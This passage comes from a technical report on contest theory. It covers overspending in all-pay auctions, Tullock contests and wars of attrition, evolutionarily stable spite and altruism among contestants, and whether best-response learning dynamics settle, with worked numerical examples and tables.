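and the average bid is V/(n−1). With two bidders and a prize of 100, every amount from 0 to 200 is equally likely. The average bid is 100 and expected total bids are 200, compared with 100 in Nash equilibrium. The two bids together exceed the prize seven times out of eight, up from half the time in Nash equilibrium.

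Half of all bids are above the prize of 100, so they lose money even when they win. They survive because the rival loses just as much on average. A player who bids 150 wins three times out of four, so they expect to receive 75 and lose 75 overall. Their rival bids 100 on average and wins the remaining quarter of the time, so the rival expects to receive 25 and also lose 75. Neither player gets ahead on average, and the same is true for every other bid from 0 to 200.

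Expected total bids fall to 133 with four bidders and 111 with ten. The Tullock contest reaches the same totals at r = n/(n−1), the highest value at which a fixed effort is stable. Raising r further makes the contest more decisive and spending less predictable, but the expected total stays at nV/(n−1).

Ireland extends the auction to bidders drawn from a larger population. The expected total of the bids is then N/(N−1) times the prize, where N is the population size, however many people bid in each auction. With a prize of 100, the expected total for pairs from a population of four is 133. If bids above the prize are ruled out, each of the four bids the full 100 half the time and otherwise chooses at random between 0 and 67, so the average bid is still 67. In a population of 100, only 2% of bids would be full bids.

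A shared prize can remove the excess over the Nash effort. If two towns lobby for the same government agency, residents who contribute nothing benefit as much as those who contribute. Leininger (2002), in *Contests over Public Goods*, finds that with two groups of equal size, only the Nash effort can be stable, and only against small deviations, because a resident who contributes nothing does better than the rest.

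### Does the prize come from the losers?

All these dissipation rates compare spending with V. In *Is it really Overdissipation?*, Leininger argues that V is the wrong yardstick because in nature no outside source supplies extra food or territory like "manna from heaven". Leininger therefore treats natural contests as transfer contests, in which the losers pay for the winner's prize. Lobbying over a tariff can be a human example, since the tariff can raise one group's income at the expense of another, which pays whether or not it lobbied against the tariff.

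If the losers share the payment equally, each pays V/(n−1). A contestant who wins with probability p and spends x then expects

pV − (1−p)V/(n−1) − x = p × nV/(n−1) − x − V/(n−1).

The last term does not depend on what the contestant spends, so a self-interested contestant behaves as if the prize were nV/(n−1) and spends rV/n, the stable effort in the original contest. Replacing V with nV/(n−1) also turns the Nash equilibrium of the all-pay auction into its stable strategy.

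Spending at the stable level never exceeds 100% of this larger stake. Four contestants who spend 120 on a prize of 100 have a stake of 133, so their dissipation rate is 90%. In the all-pay auction, the rate is exactly 100%. The calculation is correct. If losers in a real contest do pay for the prize, spending of rV/n is therefore no evidence of spite or of selection, because self-interested people would spend the same.

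Using Leininger's measure doesn't make the waste any smaller, because the effort is the same under either measure. In a transfer contest the winner's gain and the losers' payments cancel out, so the four contestants together lose the full 120, rather than the 20 they lose when the prize comes from outside. Leininger's measure therefore gives a rate below 100% in the case where the group loses more.

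Selection can also push total spending above the larger stake. Suppose two contestants compete at r = 1 and the loser actually pays the winner 100. If both spend 50, each expects to lose 50. If one raises its effort to 60, it expects to lose 50.9 and its rival 59.1, so the higher effort spreads. The stable effort is 100 each, or 200 in total, which equals the stake of 200. For any r above 1, the total would exceed the stake.

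The ceiling therefore holds only if the payoffs on which selection acts leave out the losers' payments. The original contest already accounts for a loser's missed chance to eat, by giving the loser nothing while the winner gets V. This weakens the defence that the payments can be left out because an animal that loses a piece of food has paid nothing and only missed a chance to eat. If the loss is only a missed chance, V is a fair benchmark for spending, and spending more than V is overdissipation in the ordinary sense.

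## Do wars of attrition cost more than the prize is worth?

In a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction, each contestant's spending depends only on its own effort. In a war of attrition, the first to quit determines how much both sides spend, so Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, treat it as an all-pay auction in which the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Large populations spend exactly the value of the prize on average. Small populations spend more, and the excess is over twice as large as in an all-pay auction.

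### Why no fixed waiting time lasts

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) used the model to study animal displays. Suppose each animal loses one unit for every minute of a display, and the prize is worth 100 units. Each animal chooses only how long to wait before giving up.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each minute of waiting costs 1. If every animal waits 30 minutes, each wins half the time and loses 30 by waiting, so it gains 20 on average. A mutant that waits 31 minutes wins every contest and gains 70, so its strategy spreads. Whatever the common waiting time, a mutant that waits slightly longer does better. Once that time exceeds 50 minutes, a mutant that quits at once also does better, because it breaks even while the others lose on average. No fixed waiting time is therefore stable, so a stable strategy has to choose its waiting time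 at random.

Let g(t) be the probability density of the rival quitting at time t, and S(t) the probability that it is still there. Staying a moment longer wins V if the rival quits in that moment, and costs one unit per minute as long as the rival stays. The gain and the cost balance when

Vg(t) = S(t), or g(t)/S(t) = 1/V.

The ratio g(t)/S(t) is the quitting rate, which is the chance per minute that an animal still in the contest gives up. A constant rate of 1/V gives an exponential distribution,

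S(t) = e^(−t/V),

with a mean of V. For a prize of 100, an animal quits with a chance of about 1% in each minute, however long it has already waited. The time it has spent is gone whether it stays or leaves, and the prospects ahead are always the same.

Every waiting time has the same expected payoff against such a rival, and that payoff is zero because quitting at once earns nothing. When both animals quit at a rate of 1% per minute, the contest ends at a rate of 2% per minute and lasts 50 minutes on average. Each animal therefore uses up an average of 50, for a combined average of 100.

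Since every waiting time does equally well against this mixture, its stability depends on what happens when mutants meet each other. Against a mutant that always waits m minutes, the mixture earns more than another such mutant would, by

2Ve^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m.

With a prize of 100, this advantage is always at least about 19 units, so any such mutant declines once it is common enough to meet others of its kind. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2012) credits Bishop and Cannings with showing that the exponential mixture is the only ESS.

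Individual contests can cost much more or less than the average. The total cost of a contest is exponentially distributed with a mean of V, the value of the prize, so it exceeds V in 37% of contests. In 14% it exceeds 2V, so even the winner's own cost is greater than the value of the prize.

The solution predicts that contests vary widely in length and that an animal gives no sign of when it will quit. Maynard Smith compared this with a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. Contest lengths varied widely, and eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end. But the variation is weak evidence for random waiting, because it would also arise if some fish were hungrier than others.

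Maynard Smith argues that V is the difference between winning and losing, which may be much smaller than the energy in the food, so a population can use up V in each contest without starving. If a meal contains 500 units of energy and the loser can find another by using 100, the contest is worth 100. On average, the two animals use up 100 units between them and are left with 400 each, which is what either would have had by walking away at once.

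### Waiting times in a small population

Riley pointed out in 1979 that a mutant can sometimes invade a finite population even though the population's strategy passes Maynard Smith's test. This can happen in the war of attrition. Suppose nine animals use the exponential mixture and a tenth never quits. The tenth always wins 100 but waits an average of 100 minutes, so it earns zero on average. Its opponent would have broken even on average against any of the others but now loses an average of 100. Spread over the nine animals, that is an average loss of about 11 each, so the animal that never quits does better than they do.

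We can look for a strategy that withstands this by applying Schaffer's condition to Maynard Smith's payoffs. The derivation below was done for this report and does not come from a published paper, so its result is best called a candidate equilibrium.

Chance picks pairs from a population of N. As in other pairwise contests, a stable strategy must maximise a contestant's own payoff minus 1/(N−1) of its opponent's. If a deviant stays a moment longer, its own expected payoff changes by

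Vg(t) − S(t)

per minute, as before. Its opponent's payoff changes by

−Vg(t) − S(t),

because an opponent about to quit loses a prize it would otherwise have won, and an opponent that stays has to keep paying. Subtracting 1/(N−1) of the opponent's change from the deviant's gives

[NVg(t) − (N−2)S(t)] / (N−1).

Relative payoff thus raises the gain from staying by a factor of N/(N−1), as it does in a Tullock contest. It also lowers the cost, by a factor of (N−2)/(N−1), because the opponent pays for the extra time as well. Setting the expression to zero gives

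quitting rate = (N−2)/(NV),

mean waiting time = NV/(N−2).

A contest lasts half the mean waiting time on average and both contestants pay for it, so the dissipation rate is N/(N−2). Each contestant wins half the time and has an expected payoff of −V/(N−2). For a prize of 100:

| Population (N) | Mean waiting time | Dissipation rate | Expected payoff of each | Contests that cost more than 100 | Dissipation rate in an all-pay auction |
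|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 300% | −100 | 72% | 150% |
| 4 | 200 | 200% | −50 | 61% | 133% |
| 10 | 125 | 125% | −12.5 | 45% | 111% |
| 100 | 102 | 102% | −1 | 38% | 101% |
| Very large | 100 | 100% | 0 | 37% | 100% |

With four animals, each loses an average of 50 per contest. An animal could avoid this loss by always quitting at once, but it would gain no advantage over the others. Each of the other three would win 100 without waiting in the third of its contests that are against the quitter, and lose an average of 50 in the rest, so its average payoff would also be zero. An animal that never quits gains no advantage either. It wins every prize after an average wait of 200 minutes, for a net loss of 100. Each of the other three loses an average of 200 against it and 50 in the rest of its contests, so its average loss is also 100.

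Every other waiting time also produces a tie. No single deviant earns more than those who keep to the strategy, which satisfies Schaffer's condition, but a tie leaves open what happens when several animals deviate. If k animals adopt the same alternative rule, they fall behind the others by

(k−1)/(N−1) × ∫(S(t) − S′(t))² dt,

where S′(t) is the chance that an animal using the alternative rule is still waiting at time t. This is positive for any different rule when k is at least two, so two or more such deviants do worse than the rest. A lone deviant could still spread by luck, which matters in a population of four. The solution also requires each animal to randomise. In a large population, animals with different fixed waiting times could produce the same exponential distribution, but four animals can't.

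In a population of two, the cost of waiting gives neither contestant an advantage over the other, because both wait for the same time. The only difference between them is who gets the prize. Quitting is therefore never the better choice, however small the prize and however long the contest has lasted, and the contest ends only when one of them runs out of energy or money.

The same is true in a larger population if contestants only have to beat their direct opponents, as when a firm replaces the worse salesperson in each pair. If contestants are compared with everyone in a population of three, each still loses the full value of the prize per contest on average, and could keep competing only with plenty of income from elsewhere.

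Deliberate spite has the same effect as a small population. A contestant who puts a weight of −s on the rival's payoff waits V(1+s)/(1−s) on average, so a weight of −1/3 doubles the waiting time, as a population of four does. Kirchkamp and Mill (2021), in *Spite vs. risk*, tested spite against risk aversion as an explanation for overbidding in laboratory auctions with these payment rules. They found spite a convincing explanation, which suggests that some people do put a negative weight on a rival's payoff, but not that selection produced this spite.

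### Where the larger-prize rule fails

In Tullock contests and all-pay auctions with n contestants, Leininger's rule turns the Nash equilibrium into the stable strategy by replacing the prize V with nV/(n−1). Leininger also applies the rule to the second-price all-pay auction, which is another name for the war of attrition. For two contestants and a prize of 100, the rule raises the mean waiting time from 100 to 200. But according to the derivation above, no finite waiting time is stable in a population of two.

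The discrepancy comes from one step in Leininger's proof, which treats the rivals' costs as fixed, whatever a contestant does. That is correct in an all-pay auction. If a contestant raises its bid from 60 to 80, a rival who bid 100 still pays 100. In a war of attrition, a rival prepared to wait 100 minutes waits only 60 if the contestant quits after 60, and 80 if the contestant quits after 80. The contestant's longer wait therefore raises the rival's cost, and the proof leaves out this increase.

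Suppose two contestants use Leininger's solution and one of them switches to never quitting. It always wins the prize of 100 but spends 200 on average, so it loses 100. Its rival also spends 200 on average but never wins, so the contestant that switched finishes 100 ahead. Leininger's own definition of stability does not allow a contestant to get ahead by switching. The problem remains with three or more contestants, because how much the winner spends still depends on when the runner-up quits.

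Leininger's formula gives the Nash equilibrium of a war of attrition in which the loser also has to hand the winner 100. For two contestants, its waiting times happen to match those of pairs from a population of four. But the formula cannot support Leininger's claim that evolutionarily stable spending never exceeds nV/(n−1), which would be 200 here, because two contestants who care only about relative payoff have no such limit.

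### When each side knows only its own value

So far the prize has been worth 100 to both contestants, and both have known it. In many contests the value differs from one contestant to another and a rival cannot see it, as when one animal is hungrier than the other. Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith solved this version in 1978. As Metzger (2011), in *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information*, presents it, a contestant to whom the prize is worth v waits

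T(v) = ∫₀^v w f(w)/(1 − F(w)) dw,

where F(w) is the share of contestants with a value of w or less and f(w) is the corresponding density. Nobody has to randomise. The contestants with the lowest values leave first, and each waits until the remaining rivals are quitting just fast enough to justify the cost of another moment.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 200, the formula becomes T(v) = −200 ln(1 − v/200) − v. A contestant with a value of 50 will wait up to about 8 minutes, one with 100 up to 39, and one with 150 up to 127. The contest ends when the contestant with the lower value leaves. On average, the two together spend 67 and the prize is worth 133 to the winner, so they use up only half its value.

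Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call the zero payoff of the classical solution "rather unsatisfactory" and note that it disappears when contestants' values are private. In the example, each contestant expects to gain 33, because those who value the prize highly often win quickly against rivals who value it less. This gain shrinks as values become more alike, with waiting times approaching the exponential distribution and dissipation returning to 100%.

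Private values also offset some of the overspending in small populations. In this version, the relative-payoff calculation multiplies every waiting time by N/(N−2). Expected total spending in the example rises from 67 to 83 in a population of ten, 133 in a population of four and 200 in a population of three. The prize is worth 133 to the average winner, so spending exceeds its value only in the population of three. If values were closer together, spending would also exceed the prize's value in larger populations.

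Metzger questions whether even a large population would settle at the solution for private values. The solution meets the usual test, since any contestant who alone departs from it does strictly worse. But the whole population can also move slightly away from equilibrium at once. If a few newcomers with different values join, the distribution of values changes, and so does the equilibrium, but everyone else keeps to the old waiting times.

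Selection may then fail to correct the error. A contestant gains by waiting longer if rivals are quitting fast enough at that moment, even if everyone already waits too long. Suppose waiting times are slightly above equilibrium but rise too slowly with value over some range. Rivals in that range quit in quick succession, so a contestant there benefits from waiting even longer, which moves it further from equilibrium.

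Metzger proves that such departures exist arbitrarily close to equilibrium, although they favour moving further away only for contestants who place certain values on the prize. The proof compares payoffs at only one moment, so waiting times may still return to equilibrium eventually. The classical mixture, where everyone values the prize equally, passes the strictest stability test that Metzger considers.

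### When time is the only cost

Even when waiting burns no energy, an animal in a stand-off loses the chance to look for food elsewhere. How much it loses depends on how much food it could find. Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh (2004), in *War of attrition with implicit time cost*, model a large population in which waiting has no direct cost but reduces the number of contests an animal can enter. The winner of each contest gets 1 and the loser gets a smaller reward, k.

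The contestants compete only for the difference between the two rewards, 1 − k. Among animals looking for a contest, the equilibrium waiting times are again exponential, with a mean of (1 − k) divided by what the average animal earns per minute. If an animal gives up those average earnings for each minute it waits, it gives up 1 − k by waiting for the mean time. This is the classical solution with V = 1 − k, and the contestants again use up everything at stake.

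The animals' net gain comes from the reward that even the loser receives. Suppose that the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, and that finding the next contest always takes the same time on average. Eriksson and colleagues' formulas then imply that animals spend two thirds of their time in contests and gain a third of what they would if every contest ended at once. As the loser's reward approaches zero, so does the animals' net gain. They then lose almost nothing by waiting, so waiting times grow without limit.

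The equilibrium is also unstable when the loser's reward is small. In numerical calculations for the same search time, the equilibrium appears to resist any small group of invaders if the loser gets more than about 67% of the winner's reward. Between 12% and 67%, some invaders can gain at first, but small disturbances eventually die out. Below 12%, waiting times rise and fall in a cycle. When contests are short, animals do better by outlasting their rivals, so waiting times rise. Eventually contests take so long that an animal gains more by quitting early and entering many contests, so waiting times fall.

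Eriksson and colleagues apply the result to an earlier model in which an animal that finds food sometimes eats it undisturbed and sometimes has to defend it. If contests and foraging use energy at the same rate, k is the share of finds that nobody challenges, and cycles occur only if rivals challenge more than about 88% of finds.

A direct cost of waiting makes waiting times less likely to cycle, because it works like a larger reward for the loser. *The Finite Horizon War of Attrition* (Cannings and Whittaker, 1995) models animals that play one contest after another within a fixed time. Eriksson and colleagues simulated a version of this model in which losers get nothing and finding a new contest takes one unit of time. Waiting times settled down if each unit of waiting cost more than about 13% of the prize, but kept cycling at lower costs.

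## Do envious or altruistic contestants do better than self-interested ones?

An animal can inherit a waiting time without wanting anything, but people choose their efforts to get what they want, which can include a rival doing badly or well. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study selection among such people, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. Each contestant has fixed preferences, and contestants who meet play the Nash equilibrium for those preferences. Preferences then spread according to material payoff, which is what a contestant wins minus the effort it spends, leaving out any pleasure or pain it takes in a rival's result.

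A contestant's preferences can change how its rival behaves and how much its rival earns, and both can affect which preferences spread. Self-interested contestants therefore may not do best, even though they aim directly at material payoff.

### Winning every encounter and still dying out

Leininger gives an example of a Tullock contest between two people at r = 1. A self-interested contestant maximises its own material payoff, while an envious one maximises its lead over the rival. With a prize of 90, the three possible encounters turn out like this:

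| Encounter | Efforts | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested contestants | 22.5 each | 22.5 each |
| Envious against self-interested | 40 and 20 | 20 and 10 |
| Two envious contestants | 45 each | 0 each |

A better chance of winning is worth twice as much to the envious contestant, because its rival loses whatever it gains in expected winnings. It therefore spends 40, and a self-interested rival's best reply is to spend 20. The envious contestant wins two times in three, so it expects to win 60 and has 20 left after its spending. The rival expects to win 30 and has 10 left.

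An envious contestant earns twice as much as a self-interested rival when the two meet, but envy can't spread in a very large population of self-interested contestants. A rare envious contestant almost always meets a self-interested rival and earns 20, while the self-interested contestants almost always meet each other and earn 22.5. Self-interest, however, can spread in a very large population of envious contestants, because a rare self-interested contestant earns 10 while the envious earn nothing against each other.

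The harm an envious contestant does to its rivals matters more in a small population. If one of five contestants is envious, the other four each face it in a quarter of their contests. That lowers their average payoff from 22.5 to 19.4, just below the envious contestant's 20. In a population of six the payoffs are equal, and in a larger one the envious contestant earns less than the others.

Milder envy can spread in larger populations because it barely lowers the envious contestant's own payoff. A contestant who puts a weight of 10% against its rival's payoff earns only 0.05 less against a self-interested rival than if it were self-interested too, while the rival earns 2.1 less. This contestant would do better than the rest in any population of up to 41.

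Leininger proves that when chance draws pairs from a population of N, the stable weight against the rival's payoff is 1/(N−1). For the prize of 90, this gives:

| Population (N) | Stable weight against the rival | Effort of each | Material payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 33.75 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 33% | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 11% | 25 | 20 |
| 100 | 1% | 22.7 | 22.3 |

Selection that acts directly on effort leads to the same efforts, because the effort it favours also maximises a contestant's own payoff minus 1/(N−1) of its opponent's. Leininger's proof covers only pairwise contests with r = 1.

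### What spite costs both sides

The weight on a rival's payoff that spreads differs from the weight that would serve the contestants best. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) find that when two contestants put the same weight on each other's payoff, whatever the source of that weight, mutual spite lowers their combined material payoff and mutual altruism raises it. With a prize of 90, every ten percentage points of mutual spite raise each contestant's effort by 2.25 and lower its payoff by the same amount.

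In a population of four, contestants with the stable weight earn 15 each. They would earn 22.5 each if they were all self-interested, and 30 if each gave its rival a positive weight of one third. Two firms that own shares in each other might have such a preference, and would gain from it as long as both kept the shares.

Mutual altruism helps both sides in some kinds of competition but not in others. Milchtaich and Zahojay point out that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a small amount of it can leave both worse off. They trace its benefit in Tullock contests to the stability of the equilibrium, and they extend the result to contestants with different costs and to lobbyists who are unsure which of two politicians will make the decision.

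Spite can also make contestants fight when they could have shared the prize. Suppose the two contestants can avoid the contest by splitting the 90. Self-interested contestants expect 22.5 from a contest, so both would accept a split of 30 and 60. Contestants who care only about their lead over the other expect to come out level in a contest, so the one who would get 30 prefers to fight. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) similarly concludes that in small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

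### Altruists and envious contestants in one population

The most profitable preference depends on the rival's. In Leininger's contest, the best preference against a fully envious rival is mild altruism, which places a weight of one third on the rival's payoff. The altruist spends only 11.25, and the rival spends 33.75 instead of the 40 it would spend against a self-interested contestant. The altruist earns 11.25, while a self-interested contestant would earn 10. But the envious rival earns 33.75, so the two types could not coexist for long with these payoffs.

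*Altruism and Envy in Contests* (Konrad, 2002) describes a very large population in which envious or altruistic contestants can do better than self-interested ones. Contestants meet in random pairs and compete in all-pay auctions for a prize V. Altruists value a rival's win at a fraction α of the prize. Envious contestants suffer from a rival's win as if they had lost a fraction β of the prize. Nobody can see a rival's type, but everyone knows how common each type is.

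Suppose the prize is worth 100, α is 0.4 and β is 0.6. An altruist gets satisfaction worth 40 even when it loses, so winning is worth only 60 more to it than losing. For an envious contestant the difference is 160. Envious contestants therefore always bid more than altruists. Konrad shows that the two types earn the same when the share of altruists is

β/(α+β),

which is 60% here. Each contestant then earns αβV/(2(α+β)), or 12:

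| | Altruists | Envious contestants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 60% | 40% |
| Range of bids | 0 to 36 | 36 to 100 |
| Average bid | 18 | 68 |
| Chance of winning | 30% | 80% |
| Material payoff | 12 | 12 |

Self-interested contestants would earn nothing on average in the same auction, because their bids would use up the whole prize. In the mixed population, bids use up only 76% of it.

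Each type spreads when the other is common. If everyone were envious, they would bid 80 on average, win half the time, and lose 30 each. An altruist could then bid almost nothing and break even. If everyone were an altruist, they would bid between 0 and 60 and earn 20 each, but an envious newcomer who bid just over 60 would win every time and earn 40. The population therefore returns to the mixture whenever the shares of the two types are disturbed.

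The benefits of this relationship, which Konrad calls a symbiosis, are lopsided. The envious contestants can make a profit only because altruists hold back, while the altruists would earn 20 instead of 12 without the envious. Altruism limits their losses in the mixture, since an altruist who meets an envious rival loses 18 on average, no more than another envious contestant would.

The mixture also lasts only if no one is purely self-interested. A self-interested newcomer would bid just over 36, beat every altruist, lose to every envious contestant and earn 24, twice as much as either type. Konrad concludes that self-interested contestants would eventually take over the population, even though they would then earn nothing. The model therefore shows that envy and altruism can sustain each other, but not that selection would produce either.

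### Overvalued prizes and overconfidence

Contestants can also overspend without caring about their rivals. Boudreau and Shunda (2012), in *On the evolution of prize perceptions in contests*, let the value that contestants place on the prize evolve. In a finite population, selection leads contestants to overvalue the prize, and they again spend as much as they would under direct selection on effort. When pairs compete in Tullock's contest, they treat the prize as worth N/(N−1) times its true value, where N is the population size. They would value a prize of 90 at 180 in a population of two and at 100 in a population of ten.

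Envying a rival and overvaluing the prize lead to the same behaviour because, as Milchtaich and Zahojay note, one contestant's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. A contestant that places a negative weight of 10% on its rival's success behaves as if the prize were worth 10% more.

A mistaken view of costs could have the same effect. Wärneryd (2012), in *The evolution of preferences for conflict*, finds that when the perceived cost of effort evolves, total effort is the same in populations of every size, but members of larger populations perceive effort as more costly. If the whole population competes in a single Tullock contest, two contestants would have to treat effort as half as costly as it is, and ten contestants as 90% as costly, to spend the stable amount. We therefore can't infer motive from effort alone, since a lobbyist who overspends may resent the competition, overrate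 the licence or underestimate the expense.

Overconfidence has a less predictable effect. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study contestants who believe that their effort is λ times as effective as it really is. At r = 1, with n equally overconfident contestants, each spends

λ(n−1)V/(λ+n−1)².

For five contestants and a prize of 100, the results are:

| Overconfidence (λ) | Each contestant's perceived chance of winning | Effort of each | Total effort |
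|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 20% | 16 | 80 |
| 1.53 | 28% | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 125 |
| 10.5 | 72% | 20 | 100 |

Overrating its own effort makes each extra unit seem more worthwhile to a contestant who thinks its chance of winning is small, but one who already expects to win sees little reason to spend more. With only two contestants, any overconfidence makes both expect to win, so they spend less. In this contest, overconfidence can push total effort above the value of the prize only if there are more than four contestants. With ten, each needs to overrate its effort by only about 15% for this to happen.

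Santos-Pinto and Sekeris assume overconfidence rather than asking whether it would evolve. At r = 1, selection on relative payoff would work against overconfidence strong enough to cause overdissipation, because it favours whoever spends less once total effort exceeds the prize. Selection could support milder overconfidence. For example, if five contestants all have a λ of 1.53, each spends 20, which is the stable effort. Two or three contestants would not reach the stable effort however overconfident they were.

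Something other than selection in the contest would have to sustain stronger overconfidence. People may already be overconfident when they enter. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite evidence that high-status lobbyists in Washington overrate their achievements. The people who could correct the excess may also stay out. If five contestants each treat their effort as three times as effective as it is, they spend a total of 122, and a sixth who judges the odds correctly will not compete.

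### Do rivals need to see each other's preferences?

In Leininger's example, the self-interested contestant spends 20 because it knows that its rival is envious and will spend 40. People usually can't read each other's preferences so easily. According to Alger's (2022) review, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, self-interest prevails in a large population with random pairing and hidden preferences, because a contestant's preferences can't influence a rival who doesn't know them. If preferences are visible, self-interest can be stable only if a slight change in one contestant's preferences leaves its rival's behaviour unchanged.

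Alger illustrates the second case with two people who fish in the same lake, each of whom reduces the other's return on effort. Two self-interested fishers both choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A spiteful fisher, who puts a weight of minus one half on the rival's payoff, fishes harder. A self-interested rival who can see this spite cuts their effort to 3.87, and the spiteful fisher earns 16.02, which is just enough for spite to spread, even in a very large population. If the rival couldn't see the spite, they would keep their effort at 4, and the spiteful fisher would earn only 15.75.

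In a Tullock contest between equals, it matters much less whether a rival knows a contestant's preferences. With a prize of 90, a self-interested contestant's best reply to an effort of 22.5 is also 22.5, and it barely changes if the rival's effort moves to 21 or 24. A mildly envious contestant therefore gains almost nothing from being recognized as envious. A fully envious contestant gains a little, earning 20 if its self-interested rival knows it is envious and about 17 if not. Each contestant in a self-interested pair earns 22.5, so envy does worse than self-interest in a large population in both cases.

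The result for small populations also holds when preferences are hidden. If rivals can't see that a newcomer has different preferences, they go on spending the usual amount, so the newcomer's preferences matter only through the effort it chooses. Since no effort does better than the stable one, a newcomer with hidden preferences can't do better than contestants with the stable weight of 1/(N−1).

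*On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) describes an exception to the rule that self-interest does best when preferences are hidden. In its example, two players take turns to stop a game or continue it for a larger combined reward. Self-interested players expect others to stop early, so they stop first and never find out how often continuing would have earned them more. Altruists continue and can do better. The exception depends on mistakes that experience never corrects, which are less likely in a repeated contest where everyone sees what the others spent.

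In all-pay auctions, altruists can benefit when rivals can see their preferences. When types are hidden, an altruist in a large self-interested population bids nothing and earns nothing, which is also what everyone else earns on average. Suppose instead that a self-interested rival can see that it faces an altruist who values winning a prize of 100 at only 60. The rival then has no reason to bid more than 60. Konrad's formulas for visible types, with β set to zero so that the second type is self-interested, imply that the altruist earns 12 and the rival 40. Although the altruist earns less than its rival, it would have an advantage in any population of five or more, because the self-interested members earn nothing against each other.

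That advantage would be hard to protect from impostors. A self-interested contestant who could pass for an altruist would bid just over 60, beat the unsuspecting rival every time and earn 40, more than three times what a real altruist earns. Rivals would then have good reason to stop trusting signs of altruism. Gamba cites the economist Larry Samuelson, who argued in 2001 that models of this kind should explain how preferences become visible instead of assuming that they are.

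## Where does spending settle when contestants learn or imitate?

Once spending reaches a stable level, it stays there, but contestants usually start somewhere else. They may work out a reply to their rivals' efforts, copy whoever did best, or repeat what has paid off for them before. These rules can lead the same people to different levels of spending. If four contestants share a prize of 100 in proportion to their efforts, replying to rivals points towards the Nash total of 75, while copying the best earner leads to a total of 100.

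### Replying to rivals

A contestant's best reply is the effort that would earn most against its rivals' latest efforts. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, a contestant who spends x against rivals who spend S in total expects xV/(x + S) − x. This is highest when x + S = √(VS), so the best reply is

√(VS) − S,

or nothing if S is above V. At the Nash equilibrium of n equal contestants, S is (n−1)²V/n², and the slope of the best reply is

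½√(V/S) − 1 = −(n−2)/(2(n−1)).

If everyone spends a small amount d too much, each contestant's rivals together spend (n−1)d too much. When all adjust at once, the next deviation is therefore

−(n−2)/2 × d.

With two contestants, the factor that multiplies a small error each round is zero, so errors vanish almost immediately. With three, the error halves each round and changes sign. With four, the factor is −1 and play converges very slowly. With five or more, each correction overshoots by more than the previous error, so the equilibrium is unstable.

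For example, five contestants with a prize of 100 have a Nash effort of 16. If all start at 17 and each then makes the best reply to the others' last efforts, they move to 14.5, then 18.2, then 12.5. The swings cannot grow forever, because no best reply is above 25 or below zero. Wärneryd (2018), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Contests*, shows that play under this rule can be chaotic, which may help explain why efforts in experiments often fail to settle. By contrast, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, prove that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce and demand is linear, simultaneous best replies lead either to the Nash equilibrium or to a cycle between two states.

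These swings can push total effort above the prize in some rounds. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, construct a cycle in which, for six contestants and a prize of 100, each contestant's effort alternates between 1.4 and 19.4. Total effort alternates between 8 and 117 and averages 62.5, compared with a Nash total of 83.3. If equal contestants move together and never drop to zero, their long-run average effort cannot exceed the Nash effort, because the square root in the best reply rises more slowly at high efforts.

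Smaller adjustments restore stability. If each contestant closes only a fraction of the gap to its best reply each round, that fraction times the number of contestants must be below 4, so ten contestants must each close less than 40% of the gap. Elkind and colleagues also prove that fully gradual adjustment always converges, even when effort costs some contestants more than others. They add up what each contestant could gain by switching to its best reply, and show that this total shrinks at least exponentially.

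Taking turns also helps, because later movers can see how earlier ones have adjusted. If the five contestants at 17 move one at a time, the first drops to 14.5, the second to 15.5 and the third to 16.0. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) proves that equal contestants who take turns at random converge quickly at r = 1. With two contestants, if one starts at 1, their alternating replies are 9, 21, 24.8 and then 25.0. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends convergence to r up to 1 and to any order of moves in which every contestant keeps getting turns.

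Even if contestants take turns adjusting, spending may not settle when they are unequal. Suppose a unit of effort costs the weaker contestant 1 and the stronger one 0.16. The stronger contestant puts in 25 units and the weaker replies with 25. The stronger then raises its effort to 100, and the weaker gives up. The stronger cuts back to 25, and the weaker returns. This cycle assumes that the stronger contestant chooses 25 when its rival is absent, though strictly it has no best reply, since any tiny effort wins. But Ghosh and Goldberg find similar cycles that start from much smaller amounts.

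Their simulations converged whenever the costs differed by a factor of less than 6.25. The slopes of the two best replies suggest a slightly lower limit. If the stronger contestant's cost is a fraction c of the weaker's, a small deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by −(1−c)²/(4c) each time both have moved. Deviations therefore grow, making the equilibrium unstable, once the costs differ by a factor of more than about 5.83.

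Efforts can also settle when contestants respond to the average of their rivals' past efforts instead of the latest ones, a rule called fictitious play. Five contestants who start at 17 then choose 14.5, 16.4 and 16.1. As the record grows, each round moves the average less. Until recently, proofs of convergence in Tullock contests covered only two contestants. Elkind and colleagues prove convergence for any number, provided that everyone must make some minimum effort. Like the other convergence proofs here, theirs covers r only up to 1, so it excludes the contests in which the evolutionarily stable effort exceeds the prize.

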